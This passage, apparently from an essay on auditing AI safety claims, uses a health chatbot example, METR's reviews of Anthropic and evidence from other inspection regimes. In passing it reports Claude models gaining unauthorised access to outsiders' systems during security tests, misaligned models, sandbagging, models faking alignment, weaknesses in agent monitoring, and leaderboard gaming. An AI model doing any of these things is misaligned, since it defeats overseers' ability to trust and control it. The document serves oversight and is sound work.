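LMArena had a better argument about the size of the benefit. Votes keep arriving after a model's release, so a lucky score drifts back towards the true one. LMArena estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and less as more votes come in. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, with roughly 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depended on a spread of scores the researchers had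 picked arbitrarily. LMArena's estimate is probably the better guide to the effect of luck alone. Both sides had a stake in the result, as LMArena was defending its product and many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models in the ranking.

LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could enter several versions, and that helping companies find their best model was good. The software developer Simon Willison complained that its initial response avoided the issue of companies entering dozens of models and publishing only the best score. LMArena later promised to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

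The value of finding the "best" model depends on what voters reward. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions resembling those on Chatbot Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that the result is weak evidence about human votes because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge.

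The ranked version of a model may also differ from the one people use. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, users were puzzled because it didn't seem that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* repeats TechCrunch's possible explanation that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. An auditor can similarly require the company to register each sample before drawing it. If the health company had to report all five of its samples of 100,000 conversations, they would contain about 65 dangerous answers in total, which is again a rate of 1.3 per 10,000.

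### What the auditor can do

An auditor can catch a biased choice of records by drawing conversations from the raw logs, before the company's filters have removed anything. If independent doctors then grade the conversations against a definition the auditor has approved, the company can't quietly narrow the definition or use a lenient grader. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria, not just validate the company's. The auditor can check that the logs are complete by comparing them with records kept for another purpose. If the health company's model supplier billed it for 10 million conversations and the logs contain 9.2 million, the auditor should ask the company to explain the missing 800,000.

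Auditors can catch temporary good behaviour by not telling the company in advance which days they will examine. Suppose the company relaxes its output classifier on one day in five to save money. An auditor who announces a visit may never see such a day, but one who picks ten past days at random has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one. This works only if the company is required to keep its logs long enough for the auditor to pick days afterwards.

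To catch a company that has trained its system to pass a known test, an auditor can give the system the published questions and a secret set of equal difficulty. If it answers 99% of the published questions safely but only 91% of the secret ones, the published score overstates its safety. However, secret questions don't stay secret for long. Singh and colleagues note that a company running its own model receives every question that Chatbot Arena sends to it. An auditor should assume that the company also receives the audit's questions, and replace them after each audit.

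Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the auditor. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of evaluators who hide part of their method. It also warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena, even though users write their own prompts. An auditor could publish questions once it stops using them, so others can judge whether they were fair.

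Complaints and insurance claims can expose a definition that is too narrow or a grader that is too lenient, since the people who file them don't use the company's definitions. Suppose 2% of users who receive a dangerous answer complain, so 800 such answers a month should produce about 16 complaints. If the company gets 26 while still reporting 800 dangerous answers, the auditor should be suspicious, because chance alone would produce 26 or more only about 1% of the time. At the same complaint rate, 26 complaints would correspond to 1,300 dangerous answers, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as a more prominent complaint button. Insurance claims are fewer and slower, but people have to support them with evidence, and insurers have a financial reason to get the numbers right.

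An auditor can check that the audited model is the deployed one by comparing its file and settings with those on the live servers. The auditor can also buy ordinary accounts anonymously, ask the same questions through those accounts and the official audit account, and compare the answers. This takes many repetitions because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A determined company might still hide something. Brundage and colleagues say that only their highest assurance level can rule out significant deception, and that this level isn't yet feasible.

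Staff know if a manager has told them to classify doubtful answers as harmless, but auditors may not find this in documents and data, particularly if someone has falsified the records. Auditors should therefore interview staff without their managers present, give them a way to make contact directly, and make protection from retaliation a condition of the audit. Employees may be mistaken or hold grudges, so auditors should use what they say to decide which records to pull, and base findings on those records.

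### EY and Meta's content figures

Auditors often have to start from the company's own figures because repeating all the measurements would cost too much. EY, one of the largest accounting firms, did this for Meta, which had promised in August 2020 to get an independent assessment of the numbers it publishes each quarter about harmful content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta selected EY that November and published the results in May 2022, according to its *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023), so examining a single quarter took about a year and a half. Besides choosing its own auditor, Meta supplied the data and evidence, according to Sarang's *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics* (2020).

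The most important figure is prevalence, the share of all views that showed content breaking Meta's rules. Meta estimates it by sampling views and having at least two people label each one, with another person to settle disagreements. The prevalence of hate speech on Facebook was 0.02% to 0.03% in the last quarter of 2021.

EY examined how Meta calculated these figures and the controls over the process that produced them. Meta (2022) describes some of the controls. The company computes each metric at least twice, once through its measurement systems and once with separate scripts, and compares the results. It also checks that the systems that remove content agree with those that count and publish the removals. An auditor who only checked the published number could miss two errors that cancelled out, or a fault that would distort the figure next quarter.

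In an opinion included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), EY concluded that Meta's statements about its controls and calculations were fair in all material respects. But EY gave no assurance about Meta's policies or whether Meta had identified and labelled content correctly under them. If reviewers missed a third of the hate speech in their samples, a true prevalence of 0.03% would appear as 0.02%, even if every calculation was correct.

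EY's assurance also doesn't make a metric meaningful. Meta reported a "proactive rate" of 95.9% for hate speech on Facebook, meaning it found 95.9% of the content it acted on before any user reported it. The rate excludes posts that Meta never acted on, so it could be high even if Meta missed most hate speech.

The health company's auditor would also have to examine the labels, because the company's promise depends on what counts as dangerous. Suppose that each month the company's staff dismiss about 10,000 of the automated grader's flags as false alarms. Independent doctors regrade a random 200 of the dismissed answers and judge 10 of them dangerous. That suggests about 500 wrongly dismissed answers a month, which would raise the count from 800 to 1,300. The sample is small, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval, about 240, would put the company over its limit.

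## Inspecting safeguards and the organisation behind them

Potentially fatal answers are too rare for the health company's auditor to judge by counting, so the auditor has to examine the safeguards and the procedures and people that keep them working. The auditor usually starts with the company's own safety claims.

### Listing the safety claims

The auditor writes down each safety claim in a form that evidence could contradict. The health company has promised to limit its rate of dangerous answers, but its policies and its contracts with clinics contain other claims. Suppose four of them bear on fatal answers:

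1. The output classifier scores every draft answer before the user sees it.
2. No update to a safeguard goes live without a signed test result.
3. A human takes over every overdose conversation within two minutes.
4. The head of safety can stop any update.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control.

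Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its argument in numbered claims. Its section on misalignment, which means models acting on aims their developers didn't intend, has eight, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Numbering helps a reviewer accept one claim and reject another. But claims worded as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely" are hard to refute, whereas a single overdose conversation with a three-minute wait refutes the health company's third claim.

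### Following one case through

Next the auditor traces one real case through every record it generated and every person who handled it, which financial auditors call a walkthrough. From the health company's logs, the auditor picks a mid-November conversation in which a user wrote at 2:20 a.m. that she had taken thirty paracetamol tablets. Staff have to show what happened in that conversation, not just describe what normally happens. They must produce the input filter's log entry, the model's draft, the classifier's score, and the times when the software alerted the escalation team and a human replied.

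If the log shows that the human replied after 41 minutes, the third claim is false for at least one user, and the auditor knows to check response times at night.

At each step the auditor also asks what would have happened if that step had failed. To answer this for the classifier, an engineer opens the configuration file and finds the two-second timeout, after which the system sends the draft unscored. No policy document mentions it. The timeout has never been triggered, so the classifier may have scored every answer so far, but it isn't guaranteed to score future ones.

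A second walkthrough could follow the new classifier from the first request to the day it went live. One or two cases show the auditor how the process works in practice, which may not match the flowchart, but they can't show how often it fails.

### Judging the design of each control

A control is badly designed if it would fail to prevent the harm even when everyone followed it perfectly. The auditor looks for this before testing records, because proof that staff always carried out a useless check has little value.

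The timeout is a design fault, though the remedy isn't obvious. The system could withhold unscored answers and show an emergency number. In the flu epidemic imagined earlier, that would leave a million conversations in one day without an answer, and some of those users would need one. A company could defend either withholding unscored answers or showing them. The auditor should find out whether someone responsible for safety made that choice, or an engineer trying to speed up the app.

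A less visible weakness of the release test is that it uses too few drafts. Before a new version of the classifier goes live, staff run it on 100 dangerous drafts, and it must block at least 90. Without the classifier, the assistant would give about 10,000 dangerous answers a month, so a version that blocks 90% lets through 1,000, the promised limit. A version that blocks 88% exceeds that limit by 200 but still has a 33% chance of passing the test by luck. If staff used 1,000 drafts with the same 90% pass mark, that chance would fall to about 3%.

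The auditor also reads the drafts. If none of them concerns medicine for children, a version that has become worse at catching wrong doses for toddlers will pass the test as easily as before. A signature on a test result adds little assurance if it comes from the engineer who wrote the update.

### Testing whether the controls operated

The auditor then tests operating effectiveness, which is whether each control worked in practice throughout the period. Suppose the company made 1,200 updates to its safeguards during the year, most of them small changes to filters and blocklists. The auditor draws 59 at random and asks for the signed test result behind each one. If all 59 exist, the auditor can be 95% confident that staff skipped the sign-off on at most 5% of updates, because

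0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485.

This is the same zero-failure rule that required 30,000 conversations. The sample is much smaller here because the auditor is ruling out a lapse rate of one in 20 instead of a harm rate of one in 10,000.

A lapse rate of 5% would still mean 60 unsigned updates a year, any one of which could disable the classifier. That may be tolerable for travel expenses, but it is weak assurance for a control that must never fail. The auditor would have to check 1,140 of the year's 1,200 updates to have a 95% chance of catching a single unsigned one.

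Software can match all 1,200 updates to their sign-offs in minutes, so the auditor might as well check every one. The sample of 59 is then more useful for judging whether the sign-offs can be trusted. The auditor can rerun some of the tests to see whether the results agree, and check when the manager signed. If she signed forty test results on one Friday afternoon, or signed each within seconds of receiving it, she probably didn't read them.

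If one of the 59 sampled updates has no sign-off, the upper confidence bound on the lapse rate rises from 5% to about 8%, but the reason for the lapse matters more. If, for example, the manager was on leave and nobody could sign in her place, the auditor should check every update from the weeks she was away.

Samples of this kind must come from the record of what went live, because an auditor who sampled the signed forms would never find an unsigned update. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that even a company trying to find its own failures can start from an incomplete list. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems. The search, carried out by an AI agent, found three cases but missed a set of transcripts from tests that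 also had internet access. Staff discovered those transcripts only in August, while assembling records to share with METR, and found a fourth case among them. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

A control can also stop working partway through the period. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. The health company's auditor can look for one sort of gap by comparing the number of conversations each day with the number that have classifier scores. The assistant handles about 333,000 conversations a day, and all of them should have scores. If only 290,000 have scores on some day in June, the classifier missed the rest.

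### Attacking the safeguards

Records cover only conditions that have already occurred, so the auditor also needs challenge tests. To test the timeout, the auditor can overload a copy of the assistant and count the drafts that go out unscored. To test the escalation team, the auditor can have test users report overdoses at three in the morning on several nights, after arranging for someone to tell the staff immediately that no life is at risk.

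Attacks on the filters take more imagination. Testers might ask for a dangerous dose in slang, in another language, or in pieces spread over ten messages. They should repeat the attacks with each safeguard switched off in turn, because one safeguard can hide the failure of another. Imagine that testers send 200 disguised requests:

| Safeguards switched on | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| All | 4 |
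| All except the input filter | 4 |
| All except the output classifier | 120 |

The input filter does nothing against these requests, so the company is relying almost entirely on the classifier, which the system skips under heavy load. A test with every safeguard switched on would have shown only a 2% failure rate.

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but if 200 attacks all fail, the auditor knows only that these testers didn't find one in the time they had. The rule of three would put the success rate of similar attacks below 1.5%, but real attackers won't limit themselves to those.

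Testers who can see how a safeguard is built have a better idea of which parts to test. In a three-week pilot inside OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Who can stop a release

The health company's head of safety has the power to stop an update, but has not stopped any of the year's 1,200. Perhaps none needed to be stopped. The auditor can check by looking at what happened to the updates that failed their first release test. If engineers fixed and retested them, the process worked without her intervention. If a product manager waived the test and the updates went out the same day, she has formal authority but no control in practice.

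Interviews can fill in what the records leave out. The auditor can ask engineers what happened the last time somebody objected to a release, and ask the head of safety about who decides her bonus. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to know who is responsible for what, how the company produces its documents and what incentives their writers face, because this helps auditors judge how far to trust the other evidence. The same test report deserves more trust from a team that has blocked releases without suffering consequences than from a team that has never blocked one.

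Real decisions to slow down are better evidence than an organisation chart. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. An auditor would still want to know who took those decisions. If it was the chief executive, the decision shows that the chief executive was worried, but it leaves open whether a safety team could have forced a pause against the chief executive's wishes. (A company that knows auditors count stopped releases could also hold up a few trivial ones.)

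### Internal audit at frontier companies

Many of these steps are routine for internal auditors in banks and other large companies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the same function could operate at the companies that build the most capable models. The internal audit team would report directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. It would examine the company at three layers, which differ in cost and in how long the findings stay true.

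| Layer | Examples of what the team would test | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect real behaviour; whether classifiers block harmful outputs under attack | Quickly, as attacks and models change | High |
| System | Whether logs capture the relevant interactions in live use; whether access controls protect unreleased models | More slowly | Medium |
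| Governance | Whether release gates, escalation routes and limits on overriding decisions work | Slowest | Low |

Gomez and colleagues think tests of the model give the most direct evidence of danger. But such tests offer no protection if somebody steals the model, and companies may change an unreleased model too fast for anyone to audit it. They therefore favour combining the layers, with an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists where necessary.

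Governance findings are rated as slow to go out of date, but this may be optimistic. Committees and reporting lines change slowly, but within a week a new chief executive can make people afraid to use their authority, even though the organisation chart stays the same.

The paper also divides the evidence into four kinds. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts. Procedural information covers internal reports and the designs of controls. Operational information comes from interviews, incident records and the company's own tests, and technical information comes from logs, code and monitoring systems. At the health company, the first two kinds would show no problems, because the policy gives the head of safety the power to stop updates and the release procedure requires a signed test. An auditor who receives only documents written for auditors will miss the 41-minute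 wait, which appears only in the escalation log, and the timeout, which appears only in the configuration file.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
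| 2: moderate | Months; all safeguards removable; decision records, past incidents, some training data, staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; the inside of every model; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring tools or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
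| 4: very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; short-notice site inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if investment began soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

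A level describes how sure the auditor is, whatever the verdict, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The level also limits what the auditor may say. At level 1, an auditor typically reports that testers found no evidence of some dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. At level 2, the auditor might confirm that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model.

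The health company would prefer the cheapest level, but a level 1 auditor relies on the company's own account of most of what happens inside it. The auditor could find weak filters but would not learn whether staff tested the new classifier properly or how long people who have taken an overdose wait at night. The auditor needs to know both to judge the risk of fatal answers, so the audit calls for level 2 work. This should cost a company with one product and three safeguards less than it would cost a frontier developer.

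### What deeper access adds to queries

An auditor who can only send queries sees only the final answer. Suppose the health assistant gives a safe reply to a question about overdoses. The model may have written a safe draft, or the classifier may have blocked a lethal one that scored 0.51 against a threshold of 0.50. The reply looks much the same either way, but in the second case a small change in wording could have let the lethal draft through. An auditor with access to drafts and scores can tell which happened.

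Auditors can learn more by removing the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend examining versions of a model that don't refuse harmful requests, since these show the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. Access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and internal activity gives auditors more ways to find a capability that the model doesn't show when prompted. For example, they can retrain the model slightly and see whether the capability appears. They can also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

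Auditors can learn things from company records that they cannot learn by querying a model. Meeting notes and decision logs show which warnings managers received before a release. Records of how a company used its computing power can reveal a model that it never mentioned to the auditor. An auditor can also compare statistical signatures of the audited model and the public one to confirm that they are the same.

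The health company rents its model, so it can't give the auditor the weights, but it can provide the filters, the classifier, the logs and the instructions it wrote for the model. If the company refuses without good reason to give access to something it controls, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026, with different degrees of access. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk from misaligned models had been low as of July (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They relied only on the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part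 of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

They thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, but disagreed about how much the report had shown. They called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of the safeguards or the training meant to align the models. An argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable, whereas evidence that the safeguards work could carry over to the next model, at least in part.

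The review also shows that an auditor's conclusions can depend on which version of a document they read. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could not attack the monitoring or inspect its logs, so their opinion still depended on what Anthropic had chosen to write down.

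METR had better access when it examined how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of an earlier report with less material and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR could identify a weak argument from documents, but it needed internal data to form a view on whether the company had passed its own threshold.

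However, readers could check less of the deeper assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded to the November assessment in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This argument is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's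 commercial interests, and outsiders can't judge how many of the redactions it covers.

Anthropic had already widened METR's access in mid-October, under a separate arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said the aim was to narrow the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what evaluators know. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company can't veto their findings on risk. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

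Customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. The access therefore goes beyond level 2 in some respects but falls short of level 3, under which the auditor could examine anything. METR already meets one requirement of level 3, that the auditee doesn't pay the auditor. It is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it free use of their models.

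Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report on those terms.

### The price of depth

Deep inspections are slow. METR's 11 weeks of analysis ended in late October, and its review of the July models appeared 113 days after the date it assessed. Gomez and colleagues put the average gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so the findings of a deep inspection can arrive just as a company replaces the model. Faster inspections cover less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four companies in a one-month assessment window, but only one kind of risk, that from AI agents the companies use internally.

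Companies worry that inspectors will leak what they see. Before Anthropic announced the new terms, it and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to CNA. An auditor that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

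Some ways of protecting a company's secrets barely hinder the auditor. A company can lend auditors its own computers, have them work on its premises or let them run tests inside a sealed environment. That environment should also stop the company from watching the auditor's tests. The technology for keeping each side's secrets from the other is still at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that covered only small systems not in live use.

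A small audit team can learn a lot about a large company if it chooses the records itself and reports which areas it didn't reach. Jacob Krell, who works for the security company Suzu Labs, is more sceptical. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that the six people given this access would spend most of their time keeping up with documents. He also complained that two auditors find real problems wherever they have time to look, and "The rest is sampling error dressed up as assurance." He is right about the workload, since six people can't read everything a frontier developer produces, but auditors never read everything.

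Few auditors know enough to judge all the evidence. Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models have to understand how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share the aims its developers are training it to have. The health company's auditor needs a doctor who can recognise a lethal dose, because an engineer might see nothing wrong with an amount of paracetamol that would kill a small child. The auditor also needs an engineer who can read the configuration file, since the doctor would miss the two-second timeout, and somebody who knows how to sample sign-offs.

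## What inspections miss and whether they improve safety

Given what a deep inspection costs, the health company may reasonably ask whether it would make the chatbot safer. Nobody seems to have tested this in a trial at AI companies. The closest evidence comes from factories and other workplaces, where researchers could compare sites that inspectors visited with sites they didn't.

### Injuries after an inspection

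California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but didn't. Because chance decided which workplaces were inspected, a later difference in injuries probably came from the inspections.

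Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than the others. The average injury therefore cost about 19% less, so the inspections may have reduced serious injuries more than minor ones, though a few expensive claims can change the total substantially. The researchers found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings.

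The finding that enforcement reduces injuries is informative, because many well-meant programmes achieve nothing and the same researchers got a weaker result when they studied a larger programme. Brad Hammock, a lawyer at a firm that represents employers, was unimpressed by the finding. He says in *The evidence is in* that enforcement is supposed to reduce injuries, so it would be a bigger story if it didn't.

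That programme was federal and targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Between 2001 and 2010 it chose which of them to inspect by lottery, and the researchers analysed 13,251 sites. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, sites that the lottery picked had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the three years after. If inspections had no effect, a result at least this far from zero would still occur about 7% of the time, so the finding narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

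The 3% is probably too low an estimate of a visit's effect. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the sites the lottery picked, and they visited 24% of the others within the next three years. Correcting for the missed visits alone gives a 4% reduction, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. An inspection cost the regulator about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, which is cheap even if the effect is small.

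Both trials concern visits by a government inspector who looks at the workplace itself and can penalise the employer. They are much weaker evidence about audits in which a private firm reads policies for a client. Factory hazards are also easier to recognise, because an inspector can see that a saw has no guard but can't see that a classifier has become less accurate.

For the health assistant, a 9% improvement would mean 728 dangerous answers a month instead of 800, and a 3% improvement would mean 776. The monthly count typically varies by about 28 (the square root of 800) through chance alone, so the company might not notice the smaller gain for a long time. Potentially fatal answers are far harder. At six a year, a 9% reduction would bring them down to 5.46. For an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% threshold, a trial would need

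(1.96 + 0.84)² × (6 + 5.46) / (6 − 5.46)² ≈ 308

companies of this kind with inspections and as many without, each followed for a year. There aren't that many health chatbots of this size. The case for inspecting against rare harms therefore has to rest on what inspectors find, such as the classifier's timeout.

### Plans that companies write for themselves

In the 1990s, fourteen American states began requiring manufacturers that used toxic chemicals to review their production and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed just over 31,000 plants across the country. Plants under these laws cut the total weight of their toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to change production to create less waste.

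The states chose whether to pass such laws, so those that did may have differed in other ways that reduced pollution. The plants also reported their own releases. Bennear looked into whether they had simply begun to report fewer chemicals, and a later paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, points out that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Total weight is also a crude measure, because it counts a pound of a mildly toxic chemical the same as a pound of a deadly one.

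The finding is encouraging for laws that make AI companies manage their own risks, as the EU's AI Act does, because it suggests that having to write a plan may change what a company does. But a chemical plant can measure its releases to see whether its plan is working, while a developer planning against biological weapons has nothing comparable to measure. Bennear studied laws that required planning, so her results also don't show how much an auditor adds by checking the plan.

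### What auditors ask companies to fix

Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae read safety audit reports to find out how many of the corrective actions dealt with hazards and how many dealt with paperwork. Their paper, *Audit masquerade*, concludes in its subtitle that audits provide "comfort rather than treatment" for serious safety problems. On the podcast *The Safety of Work*, Hutchinson said he was proud to work in safety but had become disillusioned with the amount of safety work he had to do because it "wasn't helping."

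The study of audit reports had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened at the same sites without an audit. The reports may also leave out dangerous machines that managers fixed during the visit. Four corrective actions from an imaginary earlier audit of the health company illustrate that some paperwork matters.

| Corrective action | What changes if staff carry it out |
|---|---|
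| Add a version number to the release checklist | The checklist |
| Have the board approve the safety policy every year | The date on the policy |
| Name a deputy for the manager who signs test results | Updates no longer go out unsigned while she is away |
| Add questions about children's medicine to the release test | Staff can catch a classifier that misses wrong doses for toddlers |

The third action is only paperwork, but it closes a real gap. It is therefore more useful to sort actions by whether they would change what a user receives than by whether they involve a document. Of the three pieces of research, this one probably applies most directly to AI, because AI audits also end in a written list of things to fix, and a missing signature is easier to write up than a weak classifier.

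### Checking that documents exist

Critics say audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, focus too much on paperwork. The Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports covered 19 services and came out at the end of 2024. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. Holznagel (2025) read most of the reports for *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* and found them repetitive and "not very ambitious".

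One of the platforms' main duties is to assess the risks they create for society, such as the spread of disinformation. In its audit of YouTube, EY inspected the criteria, thresholds and reasoning behind each risk score. Holznagel found no sign that EY had questioned the criteria or formed its own view of the risks. An auditor who works this way can confirm that a company assessed a risk without noticing that the assessment was wrong.

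Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, trace the problem to the auditors' methods. In the reports they studied, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors followed ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard. Its techniques come from financial auditing and include inspecting records, watching a procedure, questioning staff and repeating a step. Such checks suit a stable approval process, but a system that picks videos responds to each user and keeps changing, so a check on one day is weak evidence of how it will behave the next.

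EY's report on YouTube gives no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports. EY's reason was that algorithms may not always work as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. Holznagel replies, persuasively, that these risks are a reason to examine the algorithms.

A reader can often tell from an audit report's verbs that the auditors only reviewed documents. They "inspected" a policy and "obtained" a description, but never used the product. One remedy is for auditors to ask staff to name a decision that each important document changed, and then check the record of that decision. If the health company's risk register has never delayed or altered an update, it may have little effect on what the company releases.

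### Accepting the company's own criteria

The Digital Services Act uses many imprecise terms, such as "timely" and "frequently". In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its criteria and added management's definitions where they existed. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. It defined "frequently" breaking the rules as at least seven violations in a year, for which it blocked the user for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case in which EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

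EY's contract with Meta excluded "opinions of legal interpretation", and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Audit firms have some excuse for relying on platforms, because the EU's detailed audit rules require auditors to draw their criteria partly from information the platform supplies, including its benchmarks. Solarova and colleagues add that the law sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, and they worry that rigid standards would suit some platforms badly. An accounting firm may also be right to avoid giving legal opinions. But EY is then checking whether Meta follows Meta's own interpretation of the law, rather than whether it complies with the law, and a reader could easily miss the difference.

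The effect can be large. In the overdose case, the health company's user waited 41 minutes for a human instead of the promised two. Suppose the company measures the wait from when someone on the escalation team opens the alert, and that night someone opened it after 40 minutes and replied a minute later. The company would record a one-minute wait and count its promise as kept.

A criterion that repeats the company's own words without arguing for them is a warning sign. The auditor should write and explain its own definition before seeing any results, then report the result under both its definition and the company's where they differ. FTI Consulting came closer to this in its audit of X. It ran readability tests to judge whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language, and it disclosed its benchmark. Auditors who set their own criteria will sometimes disagree, which Holznagel regards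 as an asset because it brings the disagreement into the open.

Auditors gave no opinion on some provisions. EY skipped 14 for Facebook, including those on assessing and reducing risks to society, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. EY explained that the European Commission was investigating those matters and might hold significant contrary evidence. It also said that Meta had cooperated fully. An auditor that gives an opinion during an investigation risks clearing a company shortly before the regulator fines it. However, the auditor could report what it found and mention the investigation, because giving no opinion leaves readers without findings on the subjects that worry the regulator most. Readers can spot these gaps by comparing the exclusions with the open investigations. FTI continued to audit X's risk assessments during a Commission proceeding and wrote that it had seen no evidence that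 the assessments were "robust and effective".

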